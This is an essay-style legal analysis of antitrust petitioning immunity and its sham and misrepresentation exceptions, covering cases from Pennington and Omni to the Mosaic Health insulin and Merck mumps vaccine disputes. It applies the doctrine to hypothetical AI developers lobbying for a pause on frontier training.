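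Suppose the large companies say that they agreed on a wage scale only to avoid strikes, but the minutes of their meeting with the Secretary record one executive saying that higher wages would close a third of the small mines by spring. A judge could let the jury consider the minutes when deciding the purpose of the private wage agreement. But the jury could not hold the companies liable for the meeting or award damages for the order the Secretary then issued.

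Jurors may struggle to separate these uses. White ordered the new trial partly because the lobbying evidence was so "obviously telling" that the faulty instructions could not have been harmless. Footnote 3 lets the judge explain the limit to the jury, or exclude the evidence if an explanation seems unlikely to work, but gives almost no guidance on how to choose.

In the footnote, White also assumed that there was another transaction to explain. In the example, everyone accepts that the companies made a wage agreement and disputes only its purpose. But defendants often deny that they agreed on anything. White did not say whether joint lobbying can help prove that a private agreement exists, a question that also bears on the evidence pleaded against the AI developers.

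### What a complaint must contain

Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts have usually faced the question long before trial. In that case, consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They had no direct evidence of an agreement and relied on the companies' similar behavior and on circumstances that might explain it, including membership in the same trade associations. The Supreme Court ordered the complaint dismissed because a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not facts merely consistent with one. The Court worried that the cost of producing documents and witnesses would otherwise push defendants to settle even weak cases.

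This is why plaintiffs without direct evidence plead plus factors, as the states did in the Texas coal case. Courts commonly recognise as plus factors a shared motive, conduct that would be against each firm's interest if it acted alone, and a high level of communication between the firms. Joint lobbying involves much communication, so plaintiffs mention the lobbying.

Footnote 3 concerns what evidence a jury may hear, while Twombly concerns the earlier question of whether a case should proceed to the exchange of evidence. Evidence that a jury could properly consider alongside other proof might still be too weak to justify making a defendant hand over its files.

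### Failed lobbying and the price of insulin

Like Pennington, a recent case about diabetes drugs involves both lobbying and an alleged private agreement. The federal 340B programme requires drug makers to offer large discounts to hospitals and clinics that serve poor patients. Many of these providers have no pharmacy of their own and use outside ones. The number of outside pharmacies in the programme grew from 1,300 in 2010 to 23,000 in 2019. The drug makers complain that clinics and pharmacies often sell the discounted drugs at ordinary prices and share the difference.

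In 2020 AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi lobbied the government to narrow the programme. All four used the same lobbying firm and belonged to the trade association PhRMA. On 24 July President Trump issued an executive order that did very little of what they wanted. AstraZeneca privately told the health department the same day that it would restrict discounts at outside pharmacies, and Sanofi announced its own restrictions on the next business day. Eli Lilly, which had restricted one drug in May, extended its policy to the rest of its products in August, with an exception for some insulin sales. Novo Nordisk followed in December.

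Two groups of clinics, Mosaic Health and Central Virginia Health Services, sued the four companies under section 1. In a supporting brief, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI) set out the clinics' theory that the companies agreed to restrict the discounts themselves after their joint lobbying produced disappointing results. On this theory, each company would have been reluctant to do so alone for fear of losing full-price sales.

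The trial judge dismissed the case. She thought the four policies differed too much in timing and content to count as parallel conduct, and that the failure of the lobbying was an obvious innocent explanation for them. Joint lobbying gave the companies an opportunity to conspire, but she did not think it suggested that they had done so.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, revived the case in *Mosaic Health, Inc. v. Sanofi-Aventis U.S., LLC* (2025). Judge Myrna Pérez wrote that a plaintiff at this stage must show that an agreement is plausible, not probable, and that a judge should not choose between two plausible explanations before seeing the evidence. She found the policies similar enough in substance. She counted among the plus factors the shared lobbyists and the companies' seats on PhRMA's board, which had given them "ample opportunity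 to conspire".

The failed lobbying is consistent with both independent action and a private agreement. Four companies with the same complaint might have acted separately once they learned that the government would not help them, but they also had a reason to arrange among themselves what they had failed to get from the government. Sanofi's speed is weak evidence either way, because a company that announces a national policy within one business day had probably prepared it in advance, either as its own fallback or as part of a shared one.

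The Third Circuit had already held in 2023 that the AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi policies complied with the 340B statute. The antitrust case depends on whether the companies made an agreement, so that ruling does not decide it.

### The petition in No. 25-1070

In AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the four companies asked the Supreme Court to review the decision and raised two questions. One was whether *Illinois Brick*, the rule that usually limits federal damages to direct buyers, bars the clinics' claim for lost profits. The other was whether an opportunity to conspire, such as joint lobbying or trade association membership, plausibly suggests a conspiracy. They counted five federal appeals courts that refuse to treat such an opportunity as a plus factor and two, the First and Second Circuits, that do treat it as one.

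Business groups supported them on the second question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed in April 2026, argues that neither trade-association membership nor shared lobbying can support an inference of conspiracy. On membership, it relies mainly on a footnote in Twombly that responds to Justice Stevens's dissent. Stevens had quoted Adam Smith's remark that people of the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public. The majority replied that Smith would be surprised to see his pin-maker hiring lawyers just because he belonged to the same guild as a competitor who charged the same price. The footnote justifies dismissing a complaint that alleges only membership and matching prices, but it doesn't require judges to ignore membership when a complaint alleges more.

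The brief quotes Pennington's statement that joint petitioning is lawful even within an illegal scheme, and infers that courts may not use it as evidence of the scheme. It cites several trial courts that reasoned this way, including one in Maryland that refused in 1998 to infer a conspiracy from "the mere fact of meeting and lobbying". But lawful conduct can still be evidence, as Pennington's footnote 3 recognises. The brief never mentions this footnote, which begins on the same page as the quoted statement.

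The Chamber's practical argument is better. Companies in almost every industry belong to a trade association and lobby through it. If that counts as a plus factor, nearly every plaintiff starts with one, and companies may decide that lobbying together is not worth the added risk of a lawsuit. The Electric Power Supply Association made a similar argument in its brief, EPSA (2026). The companies' petition quotes a judge who suggested that trade associations might as well post a sign at their meetings warning that attending increases the risk of an antitrust suit.

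MLex's *Mosaic Health opposes US high court review of claims over diabetes treatments* (2026) reported that the clinics opposed review in July 2026. They accepted that joint lobbying alone cannot establish a plausible conspiracy, but said the Second Circuit had mentioned it almost as an afterthought, alongside stronger factors. The companies answered in AstraZeneca's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) that the dispute was about whether lobbying can add any weight to a conspiracy claim. They had asked the Second Circuit to remove the passage on lobbying, but the court kept it while amending other parts of its opinion.

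Neither side's rule seems quite right. Sharing a lobbyist is very weak evidence that competitors made a private agreement, and the Second Circuit gave it too much weight. What they said to one another while lobbying could matter a great deal. If one company had emailed the others in June to propose that they all cut off the outside pharmacies if the executive order disappointed them, a court should not ignore the email just because it came up in a discussion of lobbying. The clinics identified no such message, but they had not yet had access to the companies' files.

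In October 2026 the Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, for an opinion on the case, according to Law360's *Justices Want SG's View On 3 Antitrust Cases*. The request did not settle whether the Court will hear the case, and the Second Circuit's decision remains binding on federal trial courts in its three states. The companies cannot count on the government's support, because in the Texas coal case the Justice Department argued for a broad view of what counts as an agreement.

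## When a petition is a sham: trucking licences, a billboard ordinance and hotel films

Justice Black never explained what counted as a "mere sham", because the railroads in *Noerr* had obviously wanted the laws they asked for. The Supreme Court defined the term over the next three decades, in cases about trucking licences, billboards and hotel films. Under the sham exception, a party loses petitioning immunity if it uses the governmental process, rather than the result it asks for, to hurt a competitor.

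### Objecting to every licence

In the 1960s, a trucking company in California needed permission from a state or federal commission to acquire or transfer operating rights, and its competitors could object. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), a group of truckers accused their competitors of objecting to almost every application, "regardless of the merits". According to the complaint, the competitors paid monthly into a joint fund in proportion to their incomes, used the money to fight applications through hearings, rehearings and court appeals, and made sure that other truckers knew about the programme.

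A trucker who expects such a fight may never apply. Suppose a new route is worth $40,000 to a small company, and an application costs $5,000 if nobody objects but $60,000 if the objectors fight it to the end. The company will not apply even if it is certain to win. Its competitors then keep the route to themselves without having to persuade any official.

The trial judge dismissed the case, but all seven justices who took part agreed that it could go to trial. Justice Douglas, writing for five of them, first extended petitioning immunity to requests made to agencies and courts. Truckers may therefore jointly oppose a competitor's application, even if they hope to put the competitor out of business. But the immunity does not cover a campaign to keep competitors from getting a hearing at all. Douglas wrote that a single baseless objection might go unnoticed, but a pattern of them could show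 that the objectors were abusing the process.

According to Patel's 2024 student comment, *Free Markets and Free Speech*, the objectors had won more than half of their cases. Many of their objections must therefore have been sound. The allegation that they would have objected whether or not they had good grounds exposed them to liability.

Justice Potter Stewart, joined by William Brennan, thought Douglas had retreated from *Noerr*. Douglas had written that an agreement to petition jointly does not necessarily give the petitioners immunity, and Stewart replied that *Noerr* had held that it does. He would have allowed a trial only because the truckers might prove that the objectors wanted to discourage others from going to the commissions and courts, rather than to obtain rulings there. Douglas had also listed perjury, bribery and other "reprehensible" practices that might lead to antitrust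 liability. In *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, Elhauge (1992) describes how this list stretched the idea of a sham to include improper methods that succeeded in influencing government. The Court's next major decision on the sham exception brought the exception much closer to Stewart's view.

### A limit on billboards

That decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991), is the most useful of the sham cases for firms that want government to limit output. Columbia Outdoor Advertising, a family business, had put up billboards in Columbia, South Carolina, since the 1940s, and by 1981 it controlled more than 95 percent of the local market. The mayor and other members of the city council were friends of its majority owner, and the company sometimes gave their campaigns money and free billboard space. In 1981 Omni Outdoor Advertising,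 a Georgia company, began putting up billboards in and around the city.

Columbia Outdoor responded by building more billboards and modernising its old ones. According to Omni, Columbia Outdoor also charged artificially low rates, spread false rumours and tried to get Omni's customers to break their contracts. Its executives meanwhile asked city officials to restrict new billboards. Some residents and newspaper writers also objected to what one paper called "billboard jungles".

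In the spring of 1982 the council made every new billboard downtown subject to its approval. It then imposed a 180-day moratorium on new billboards throughout the city, except those it authorised. A state court struck this ordinance down because it gave the council unlimited discretion. The city asked the regional planning authority for a study, held public hearings, and in September passed a second ordinance that restricted the size, location and spacing of billboards. The spacing rules benefited Columbia Outdoor, which already had its billboards in place, and seriously hindered Omni.

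Omni sued the company and the city that November. In 1986 a jury found that they had conspired to restrain trade and monopolise the market, and awarded $1 million before trebling. Columbia Outdoor would have had to pay all of it, because a 1984 statute protects local governments from antitrust damages. The trial judge set the verdict aside, an appeals court reinstated it, and in April 1991 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by six votes to three.

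Justice Scalia's majority opinion dealt with the ordinance first. State-action immunity does not automatically cover cities, but it protects a city that restricts competition under a power the state gave it, if such restrictions are a foreseeable result of that power. South Carolina had given its cities the power to zone land, and zoning regularly keeps out new competitors.

Justice Stevens argued in dissent that this was not enough, and that the state had to authorise economic regulation of a particular industry, by which he meant public control over its prices and output. Scalia replied in a footnote that a limit on billboards "assuredly is" a limit on the billboard industry's "output". The majority therefore knew that a dominant firm had asked for and obtained an output restriction that fell mainly on its competitor.

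### Process and outcome

The appeals court had thought that the jury could treat Columbia Outdoor's lobbying as a sham because the company was trying to interfere with Omni's business. Scalia replied that the court had overlooked the word "directly" in Black's definition. Columbia Outdoor wanted to hurt Omni, but through the ordinance, which could not hurt Omni until the council passed it. In a sham, the petitioner uses the process itself, rather than its outcome, to harm a competitor. Scalia's example was a firm that files frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application to cause expense and delay, with no expectation of blocking the licence.

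A rough way to apply this distinction is to ask whether the petitioner would gain anything if officials considered its request at length and then refused it. Columbia Outdoor would have gained nothing, because Omni could have gone on building while the council considered the request. A trucker that objects to every licence gains from each month a competitor waits for a decision, even if the competitor gets the licence.

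The appeals court had also pointed to Columbia Outdoor's wish to delay Omni's entry into the market. Scalia answered that wanting delay does not make lobbying a sham unless the petitioner seeks to cause the delay only through the lobbying itself. The 180-day moratorium that delayed Omni was an act of the council.

Omni's best argument was that it never got a fair hearing because officials had not genuinely considered any view that conflicted with Columbia Outdoor's. This sounds like the complaint in *California Motor Transport*, but Scalia limited that case to petitioners who do not care about the outcome. Anyone who lobbies hopes that officials will ignore the other side, and he did not think the Sherman Act should regulate how lobbyists try to achieve this. Other laws might give Omni a remedy if the city had treated it wrongly. He added that Columbia Outdoor's lobbying had been "if anything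 more in earnest than it should have been". The three dissenters accepted this part of his reasoning, so all nine justices agreed that the campaign was not a sham.

### Officials who agree with the petitioner

Omni had a second argument against immunity. Earlier opinions had suggested, without deciding, that a firm might lose its protection if it conspired with officials to restrain trade, and at least one federal appeals court had adopted such a rule. The jury had found such a conspiracy. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this exception fully for the first time and rejected it for both the company and the city.

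Scalia's main reason was that a successful petition usually ends with officials agreeing to do what the petitioner asked. If that agreement counted as a conspiracy, petitioners would be safe mainly when they failed. Omni proposed limiting the exception to corrupt decisions, and a builders' association that supported Omni proposed limiting the exception to decisions against the public interest. Scalia thought neither limit was workable. Almost all regulation helps some people at the expense of others, and a critic could easily describe the raisin programme in *Parker v. Brown* as a conspiracy of growers against consumers. Under either proposal, officials might be personally liable if a jury later disagreed with them about what was good for the city.

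Scalia also rejected a rule that would remove immunity only for bribery or other crimes, though it would be easier to apply. He reasoned that a bribe does not show whether the resulting law is good or bad. A mayor may take money for a decision that the public interest required anyway, and a company that bribes two members of a council may still have persuaded the rest honestly. Congress punishes bribery through other statutes. Scalia's reasoning makes it hard for lower courts to adopt the bribery exception that Tim Wu's examples seem to support, so the change would probably have to come from Congress or the Supreme Court.

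Stevens argued that officials can adopt a lobbyist's position without having agreed with the lobbyist to do so. He thought such agreements were rare, and that courts could detect them the way they detect secret agreements between business executives. Judges worried about baseless accusations could, in his view, demand stronger proof instead of granting immunity. He also cited an English decision of 1602 that struck down a playing-card monopoly Queen Elizabeth had granted to a subject. Scalia answered that a jury could recognise a decision that was wholly independent, or one made only to carry out a private deal. But he thought almost all real decisions fall between the two, and he doubted that anyone could say which of those were unlawful.

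Steven McCracken, the builders' lawyer, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Shields Local Officials From Antitrust Suits* that a back-room deal or campaign contributions could now decide who gets the business. As far as antitrust law goes, he was largely right. Scalia's reasoning is convincing where the evidence consists of friendships and campaign donations, which are common in local politics and prove little. It is less convincing where a bribe is proved, because a jury can identify a bribe without judging the public interest.

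The Supreme Court still told the appeals court to consider whether Omni could have a new trial over Columbia Outdoor's low rates, rumours and broken contracts. As in *Pennington*, the lobbying did not protect these private acts. Scalia also repeated that a state cannot protect private firms simply by giving them permission to violate the Sherman Act. A city that sets the distance between billboards imposes the restraint itself, but a law that merely let billboard companies agree on the distance would not make their agreement immune.

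He left open whether a state keeps its immunity when it acts as a buyer or seller instead of a regulator. If it does not, the effect on those who petition it is unclear, because *Pennington* had protected a joint request to the Tennessee Valley Authority about which coal to buy.

### Films in a Palm Springs hotel

Scalia's distinction is harder to apply to a lawsuit, because a company that sues a competitor usually wants to win and also knows that the suit will be expensive for the other side. The Supreme Court took up this problem two years later. La Mancha, a resort hotel in Palm Springs, had bought more than 200 films on videodisc, which it rented to guests to watch in their rooms. Its operators also hoped to sell disc players to other hotels. Columbia Pictures and seven other studios owned the copyrights and licensed films to a cable service for hotel rooms. In 1983 the studios sued the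 operators for showing the films in public without permission.

The studios lost because the courts held that a hotel room is not a public place. The operators had meanwhile filed an antitrust claim calling the copyright suit a sham to protect the studios' own hotel business. They argued that the studios had not honestly believed they would win, but didn't dispute that the studios had reasonable legal grounds.

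In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), Justice Clarence Thomas held that this did not matter. To be a sham, a lawsuit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed. A suit that succeeds is by definition not a sham, and one that fails may still have been reasonable. Only if the suit was baseless may the court consider the second condition, that the party that sued was trying to hurt a competitor through the process of litigation instead of its outcome. The studios' suit was not baseless, because the law was unsettled when they brought it and they might well have won in two other federal circuits.

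The order of the two questions matters because a judge can often decide whether a suit had a reasonable legal basis without hearing witnesses. If it did, the company that brought it never has to hand over its files on why it sued, and the operators in this case never saw the studios' files. Proving a sham only removes the immunity, and the plaintiff must still prove an antitrust violation.

Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the studios should win, but thought Thomas's test too generous for harder cases. Stevens quoted Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, who pointed out that some claims with a legal basis would never be worth bringing for their own sake. Suppose a large company can spend $500,000 on a lawsuit that has a one in five chance of winning $1 million. On average the suit returns $200,000, so the company will sue only if it gains something else, such as a look at a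 small competitor's trade secrets or the chance to run up its legal costs. Under Thomas's test the suit is probably immune, since a reasonable litigant could see a realistic chance of success. The test will protect some predatory lawsuits, but without it almost any company that sued a competitor could face a second trial about its motives.

### How the Ninth Circuit varies the test

A request to a legislature for a new law doesn't have to satisfy any existing legal rule, so it makes little sense to ask whether it had a realistic chance on the merits. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, dealt with this difficulty in a case about kidney dialysis. In 1991 Sheldon Kottle, a doctor, asked Washington State's health department for permission to open two dialysis centres in King County. Northwest Kidney Centers, the only provider there, opposed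 him, and the department refused. In 1995 Northwest applied to open a centre at the same location. According to Kottle, Northwest's own figures showed that it had known of a need for more dialysis for the past 15 years.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Kottle v. Northwest Kidney Centers* (1998), Judge Wallace Tashima made the sham exception depend on who receives the request.

| Who receives the request | When the request is a sham |
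|---|---|
| A legislature, or an official with broad political discretion | Almost never |
| A court, in one lawsuit or a handful | When the suit is baseless and conceals an attempt to interfere with a competitor's business |
| A court, in a series of lawsuits | When a party has a policy of suing without regard to merit, in order to injure a competitor |
| An agency that must follow enforceable standards | In the same circumstances as for a court |

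Courts and agencies of this kind also have less tolerance than legislatures for deliberate lies.

Tashima called the sham exception "extraordinarily narrow" for legislatures. A group that asks for the same law every year and always fails has done nothing wrong, and antitrust liability for that persistence would destroy the right to petition. Executive officials vary a great deal in how political their decisions are. The Ninth Circuit had treated the Interstate Commerce Commission like a court but a San Francisco permit board like a legislature, because the board's decisions were essentially political. Tashima gave trade negotiators and other presidential advisers as examples of officials whose decisions are openly political.

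Washington's health department held hearings at which the parties could have lawyers and question witnesses. It had to give written findings, and the losing applicant could appeal. Tashima therefore treated the department like a court, but Kottle still lost. The company's opposition had succeeded, so it was not baseless, and two applications were too few to make a pattern. Kottle also accused the company of lying to the department but did not say clearly enough what the lies were.

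The Ninth Circuit also bases petitioning immunity directly on the First Amendment, not only on a reading of the Sherman Act. It therefore applies the immunity to state antitrust claims, so a plaintiff in California gains little by suing in federal court under a state statute instead of the Sherman Act.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how to decide whether a series of lawsuits is a sham. In *California Motor Transport*, the abuse was the objectors' policy of opposing everyone, even though they often won. Thomas's test in the hotel case seems to protect any suit with a reasonable basis. The Ninth Circuit reconciles the two by applying Thomas's test to a single suit and the older approach to a series. Patel counts the Second, Third, Fourth and Tenth Circuits as agreeing with it. The First and Seventh Circuits apply Thomas's test to every filing in a series.

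The difference can decide a case. In 2017 the First Circuit considered 24 filings by the cable company OneLink against Puerto Rico Telephone. It assumed none had won anything meaningful, but the trial judge had examined each and found it objectively reasonable. Under the First Circuit's approach, 24 reasonable filings cannot together be a sham. In the Ninth Circuit, Puerto Rico Telephone could still have tried to prove that OneLink filed without caring whether its filings had merit. The Ninth Circuit's approach seems closer to the trucking decision, which Thomas cited with approval and did not overrule.

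Patel also writes that the sham exception "applies only to lawsuits", which is too narrow. Most of the objections in *California Motor Transport* began before commissions, Scalia's standard example in the billboard case was an objection to a licence, and the Ninth Circuit applied the exception to a health department. Patel's own accounts of the first two cases include these facts. Black's original remark was about a publicity campaign. Thomas's two-part test, however, is for lawsuits, since he wrote that he was defining the exception as it applies to litigation. A company that relied on Patel's statement could overlook the real risk of objecting to competitors' licences.

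### When asking for an AI pause would be a sham

Suppose the leading AI developers ask Congress to forbid anyone to train a model more powerful than those already on sale. Their position would be much like Columbia Outdoor's. Their products are already in place, newcomers would find it harder to catch up, and everyone could spend less on training. These advantages don't make the request a sham, because the developers want the law and can gain the advantages only if Congress passes it.

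Evidence that the firms hoped to gain from a pause would even help them show that their petition was not a sham. If an executive wrote that a legislated pause would save the company $2 billion in training costs, the message would show that the company really wanted Congress to act. A plaintiff might still use the message to show a motive for a private agreement, which is a separate accusation.

It also would not matter that Congress was unlikely to agree. Sincere campaigns often fail for years, and the Ninth Circuit would not ask whether a request to a legislature had a realistic chance. The court would probably treat a request to the president for an executive order the same way, since that decision is also political.

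A developer's petition would come closer to a sham if the developer wanted the debate and not the law. Suppose a start-up needs to raise money for its first large training run, and an established competitor promotes a bill to pause such runs. The competitor predicts in an internal memo that the bill will die in committee, but that the hearings will frighten the start-up's investors until spring. The competitor would then gain from the process even if Congress rejected the bill.

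Stevens described a similar case in his opinion on the hotel films. In *Westmac v. Smith* (1986), the defendants had lobbied against a company that needed to sell bonds. One of them told its lawyer to sue if the lobbying failed, because then the "bonds won't sell". The delay allegedly bankrupted the company, but the Sixth Circuit refused to treat the lawsuit as a sham, over the chief judge's dissent. The start-up might do better with a memo admitting the bill was hopeless, but it would still have to overcome the very broad protection for lobbying a legislature. *Noerr* also bars claims over reputational harm that is a side effect of a genuine campaign.

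A developer might also endorse a pause in public while its lobbyists quietly work against it. That probably would not be a sham in the legal sense, though many people would call it one. The company may only want good publicity, and hypocrisy about a bill does not by itself restrain trade.

The risk would be greater if Congress created a licensing system. Suppose a new agency had to approve every large training run under written safety standards, after a public hearing and with a right of appeal. Suppose also that the established developers set up a joint fund and objected to every newcomer's application before reading it. This would repeat the conduct in *California Motor Transport*, and the Ninth Circuit would probably treat the agency like a court. If the developers objected only when they had a serious safety argument, they would keep their immunity, even if they also hoped to keep the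 newcomer out.

Petitioning immunity does not cover a private agreement among developers to pause, so customers who allege one do not need the sham exception. They would have to prove that the developers made the agreement, but not that the developers were insincere about wanting a law.

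## False statements to government: the Merck mumps vaccine case

The sham exception fits badly when a firm lies to government, because the firm usually does want the result it asks for. In *Noerr* the Supreme Court tolerated deception in a publicity campaign. But in *California Motor Transport*, Justice Douglas warned that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" have no immunity in adjudication, where a court or agency applies set standards to a particular party. Justice Thomas later said in the hotel film case that the Court had not decided whether a litigant can lose its immunity through fraud.

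The Court recently had a chance to decide this in a dispute over a mumps vaccine. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2024), in *In re Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation*, held for the Third Circuit that Merck was immune even if it had misled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Merck denies misleading anyone, but because it sought judgment without a trial, the courts had to resolve factual disputes in favour of the doctors who sued it.

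### The numbers on the label

From 1967 to 2022 Merck was the only company with a licence to sell a mumps vaccine in the United States. Reported cases fell from 152,209 in 1968 to 231 in 2003, although outbreaks returned in 2006. The antitrust dispute is about the vaccine's label, on which Merck promised at least 20,000 infectious units of live virus per dose and a shelf life of 24 months, and said that 96 percent of people in certain studies had developed antibodies. Nobody in the case claims that the vaccine is unsafe or ineffective.

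Live virus loses strength in storage. Merck had read the 20,000 figure as a minimum for doses leaving the factory, but in the late 1990s the FDA decided that it meant the minimum at the end of the shelf life. In 1999 Merck raised the starting amount to 100,000 units at the agency's direction, but this did not change the doses it had already sold. In a February 2001 warning letter, the FDA threatened Merck's licence and asked how strong the older vaccine would be at expiry.

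Merck's staff had identified about 225 batches that might fall below the label figure. Drafts of the reply mentioned these batches, but the final version did not. It estimated that a dose starting at 20,000 units would have about 4,000 left after two years, so the FDA knew that older doses could be far too weak. Merck also told the agency that the extra virus had fixed the problem in newer doses. The FDA closed the matter in April 2001 without a recall. An internal estimate in 2002 put about 7 percent of the newer batches below the label figure at expiry, though Merck's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) reports that later monitoring found none.

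Merck also ran a clinical trial to show that a weaker vaccine would produce a similar antibody response. The doctors say Merck designed the trial to get the result it needed. Early tests against naturally occurring mumps strains gave rates well below 95 percent, so Merck tested against the vaccine's own strain instead. FDA inspectors later found that laboratory staff had changed raw data without justification. Merck replied that correcting the data did not change the result. In 2007 the agency accepted data from a different antibody test and let Merck lower the label figure to about 12,600 units.

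### How a label could keep a competitor out

GSK, which sold a mumps vaccine in Europe, began seeking American approval in 1997. It had to show that its vaccine was not inferior to Merck's, so it planned its trials around Merck's label. If a label gives a response rate of 96 percent when a sound test would find 85, an equally good competitor that scores 85 on the sound test will seem inferior.

Merck had set up a task force in 1996 whose plans included steps to "delay and disrupt" GSK's launch. Each month without GSK brought Merck another $10 million in revenue. With its own antibody test, GSK could not reach the response rate the FDA required. In 2012 the FDA let GSK use Merck's test, which had become commercially available, and in 2022 the FDA approved GSK's vaccine.

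The FDA put GSK's first trials on hold over safety data and other concerns, and GSK later set the project aside because it expected low sales and had other priorities. GSK's representative testified that the company knew of no statement on Merck's label that had kept it out of the market, but also that it had based its whole trial plan on matching that label.

Doctors who bought Merck's vaccine sued in 2012 under section 2 of the Sherman Act, claiming that Merck had unlawfully kept its monopoly and overcharged them. In 2023 Judge Chad Kenney ruled that a jury should hear the antitrust claim, and Merck appealed.

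### Why a successful falsehood kept its immunity

The Third Circuit reversed Kenney 2–1 in October 2024. Montgomery-Reeves first rejected the argument that Merck had only given answers the FDA required. A required answer is still a petition if it tries to persuade an agency to use its discretion. Courts treat a filing differently when the agency has no decision to make, such as when a drug company lists a patent in an FDA register and the agency publishes the entry without checking it.

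She then applied the two-part sham test. Under the first part, the Third Circuit ignores any falsehoods in the petition and asks whether the rest had a reasonable basis. Under the second, the plaintiff must also show that the petitioner meant to do harm through the process rather than its outcome. Merck wanted the label approved, and the doctors conceded that the process itself had not injured them. They therefore lost even on the assumption that Merck's petition had no reasonable basis without the alleged misstatements.

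The doctors also argued that Merck's label was an ordinary commercial statement, which Merck chose to print and distribute. Montgomery-Reeves answered that the label could delay GSK only because the FDA had approved it and would hold competitors to it. She also treated Merck's omissions as part of its petition, since anyone who writes to an agency must decide what to leave out. She declined to recognise a separate exception for fraud, because the doctors had disclaimed one and she read two Third Circuit decisions from 1999 as rejecting it.

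The sham test thus gives its firmest protection to a lie that works, although such a lie corrupts the decision itself.

### Shwartz's exception for misrepresentation

Judge Patty Shwartz dissented. She would have denied immunity for a false statement in an adjudication if it was both knowingly false and material, meaning that it changed the outcome.

To decide whether a proceeding is an adjudication, she looked at the agency's role, how formal its fact-finding was, its exposure to political influence, whether people gave evidence under penalty of perjury, and whether it applied definite standards that a court could review. She thought Merck's exchange with the FDA was an adjudication because expert staff were weighing evidence about one company's compliance, false statements to them were a crime, and a court could have reviewed any sanction. Merck replied that the FDA had held no hearing,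 had issued no written findings, and had simply received three submissions out of the hundreds Merck made about the vaccine.

Shwartz also thought a jury could find a violation without considering those submissions. The doctors had evidence that Merck kept using the label after it had reason to doubt the label's accuracy, and that it did so to keep GSK out of the market.

She counted eight other federal appeals courts that recognise an exception for misrepresentation or suggest that one exists. The American Antitrust Institute (2024), supporting the doctors, counted six. Merck argued that at most one or two had decided the question. The counts differ partly because courts have often stated the exception in cases where it did not apply, as the Seventh Circuit did in two cases about political proceedings and the Ninth Circuit did in *Kottle*, the dialysis case. In 1986, however, the Eleventh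 Circuit let a hospital sue over alleged misstatements to a state licensing authority.

In February 2025 the Third Circuit refused to rehear the Merck case, though three judges voted to rehear it. In Chatom Primary Care's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the doctors asked the Supreme Court whether intentional deception in an adjudication is immune "so long as the deception succeeds". Merck answered that the doctors had given up this argument in the lower courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, No. 25-45, on 20 October 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Chatom Primary Care, P.C., v. Merck & Co., Inc* (2025).

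The Supreme Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it, so the appeals courts remain divided. The two 1999 decisions bind later Third Circuit panels, but the Merck opinion does not.

Merck's materiality defence was stronger than its immunity defence. In 2019 David Kessler, a former head of the FDA and the doctors' expert, got the trial court's permission to send his findings to the agency. He urged the FDA to revise the label, but it took no action. Merck argues that this proves the alleged misstatements never mattered. The FDA's inaction is strong evidence about the antibody claim, which is still on the label. It is weaker evidence of what the FDA would have done in 2001 if Merck had told it about 225 batches that doctors might still have been using. A jury could have considered that question, along with GSK's own reasons for delay.

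### Unocal's patents and California's gasoline

The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile taken a position much closer to Shwartz's. In March 2003 it accused the Union Oil Company of California (Unocal) of deceiving the California Air Resources Board while the board was writing rules for cleaner gasoline. Unocal had allegedly told the board and competing refiners that it had no patent rights in certain emissions research, or would not enforce them. Mondaq's *FTC Alleges Unocal Used Patent Ambush to Gain Monopoly Power* describes how the board then unknowingly adopted rules that substantially overlapped with Unocal's patents, so that a refiner could infringe the patents by obeying the rules.

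According to the Federal Trade Commission, an administrative judge dismissed the complaint in November 2003, holding that petitioning immunity covered Unocal's dealings with the air board. The board disagreed, and joined California and many other states in supporting the complaint in the California Attorney General's *Brief of the States of California* (2004). Its support weakens the objection that antitrust courts insult an agency when they ask whether somebody deceived it.

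The five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reinstated the case against Unocal in 2004. They held that misrepresentation can defeat immunity only in limited circumstances. The petitioning must take place outside politics, and the falsehood must be deliberate, factually verifiable and central to the outcome. It must also be possible to prove and remedy the effect without undermining the agency that was deceived. Unocal later settled with the FTC, so no appeals court reviewed this reasoning. The company also paid $48 million to settle private suits, according to the law firm Tycko & Zavareei.

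### Why lies to legislators are different

Legislators expect the people who lobby them to exaggerate, and they hear from opponents eager to point it out. Their decisions also depend on values, not only facts. If 60 senators vote for a bill after months of argument, a court can hardly tell how many would have voted differently without one false statement, and it would have to examine their motives to find out.

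An adjudicator is supposed to decide from a record under a known standard. Chatom Primary Care's *Reply Brief in Support of Certiorari* (2025) relies on this difference between adjudication and other government decision-making, which comes from a leading antitrust treatise. A court can often replace a false figure with the true one and see whether the adjudicator's decision still stands.

Agencies also depend on facts that only the regulated firm has. In 1971 the Fifth Circuit denied immunity to gas producers who had filed false information with a state agency. The producers had exclusive control of the relevant facts, and the agency had no real way to verify them. Merck argues that *California Motor Transport* overruled this decision the next year by extending immunity to adjudication, but the concern about dependence applies even if immunity covers adjudication.

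Courts that look mainly for hearings and sworn witnesses may miss how much an agency depends on a petitioner's honesty. GSK was not part of the correspondence between Merck and the FDA, so it could not correct anything Merck wrote. Merck argued that the exchange was too informal to be an adjudication, but that informality made the FDA more dependent on Merck's honesty. California's air board was writing general rules, which looks more like legislation, but it too had reason to rely on what Unocal said about Unocal's own patents. The FTC's approach therefore seems better than a strict division between legislatures and adjudicators, though it is harder to predict.

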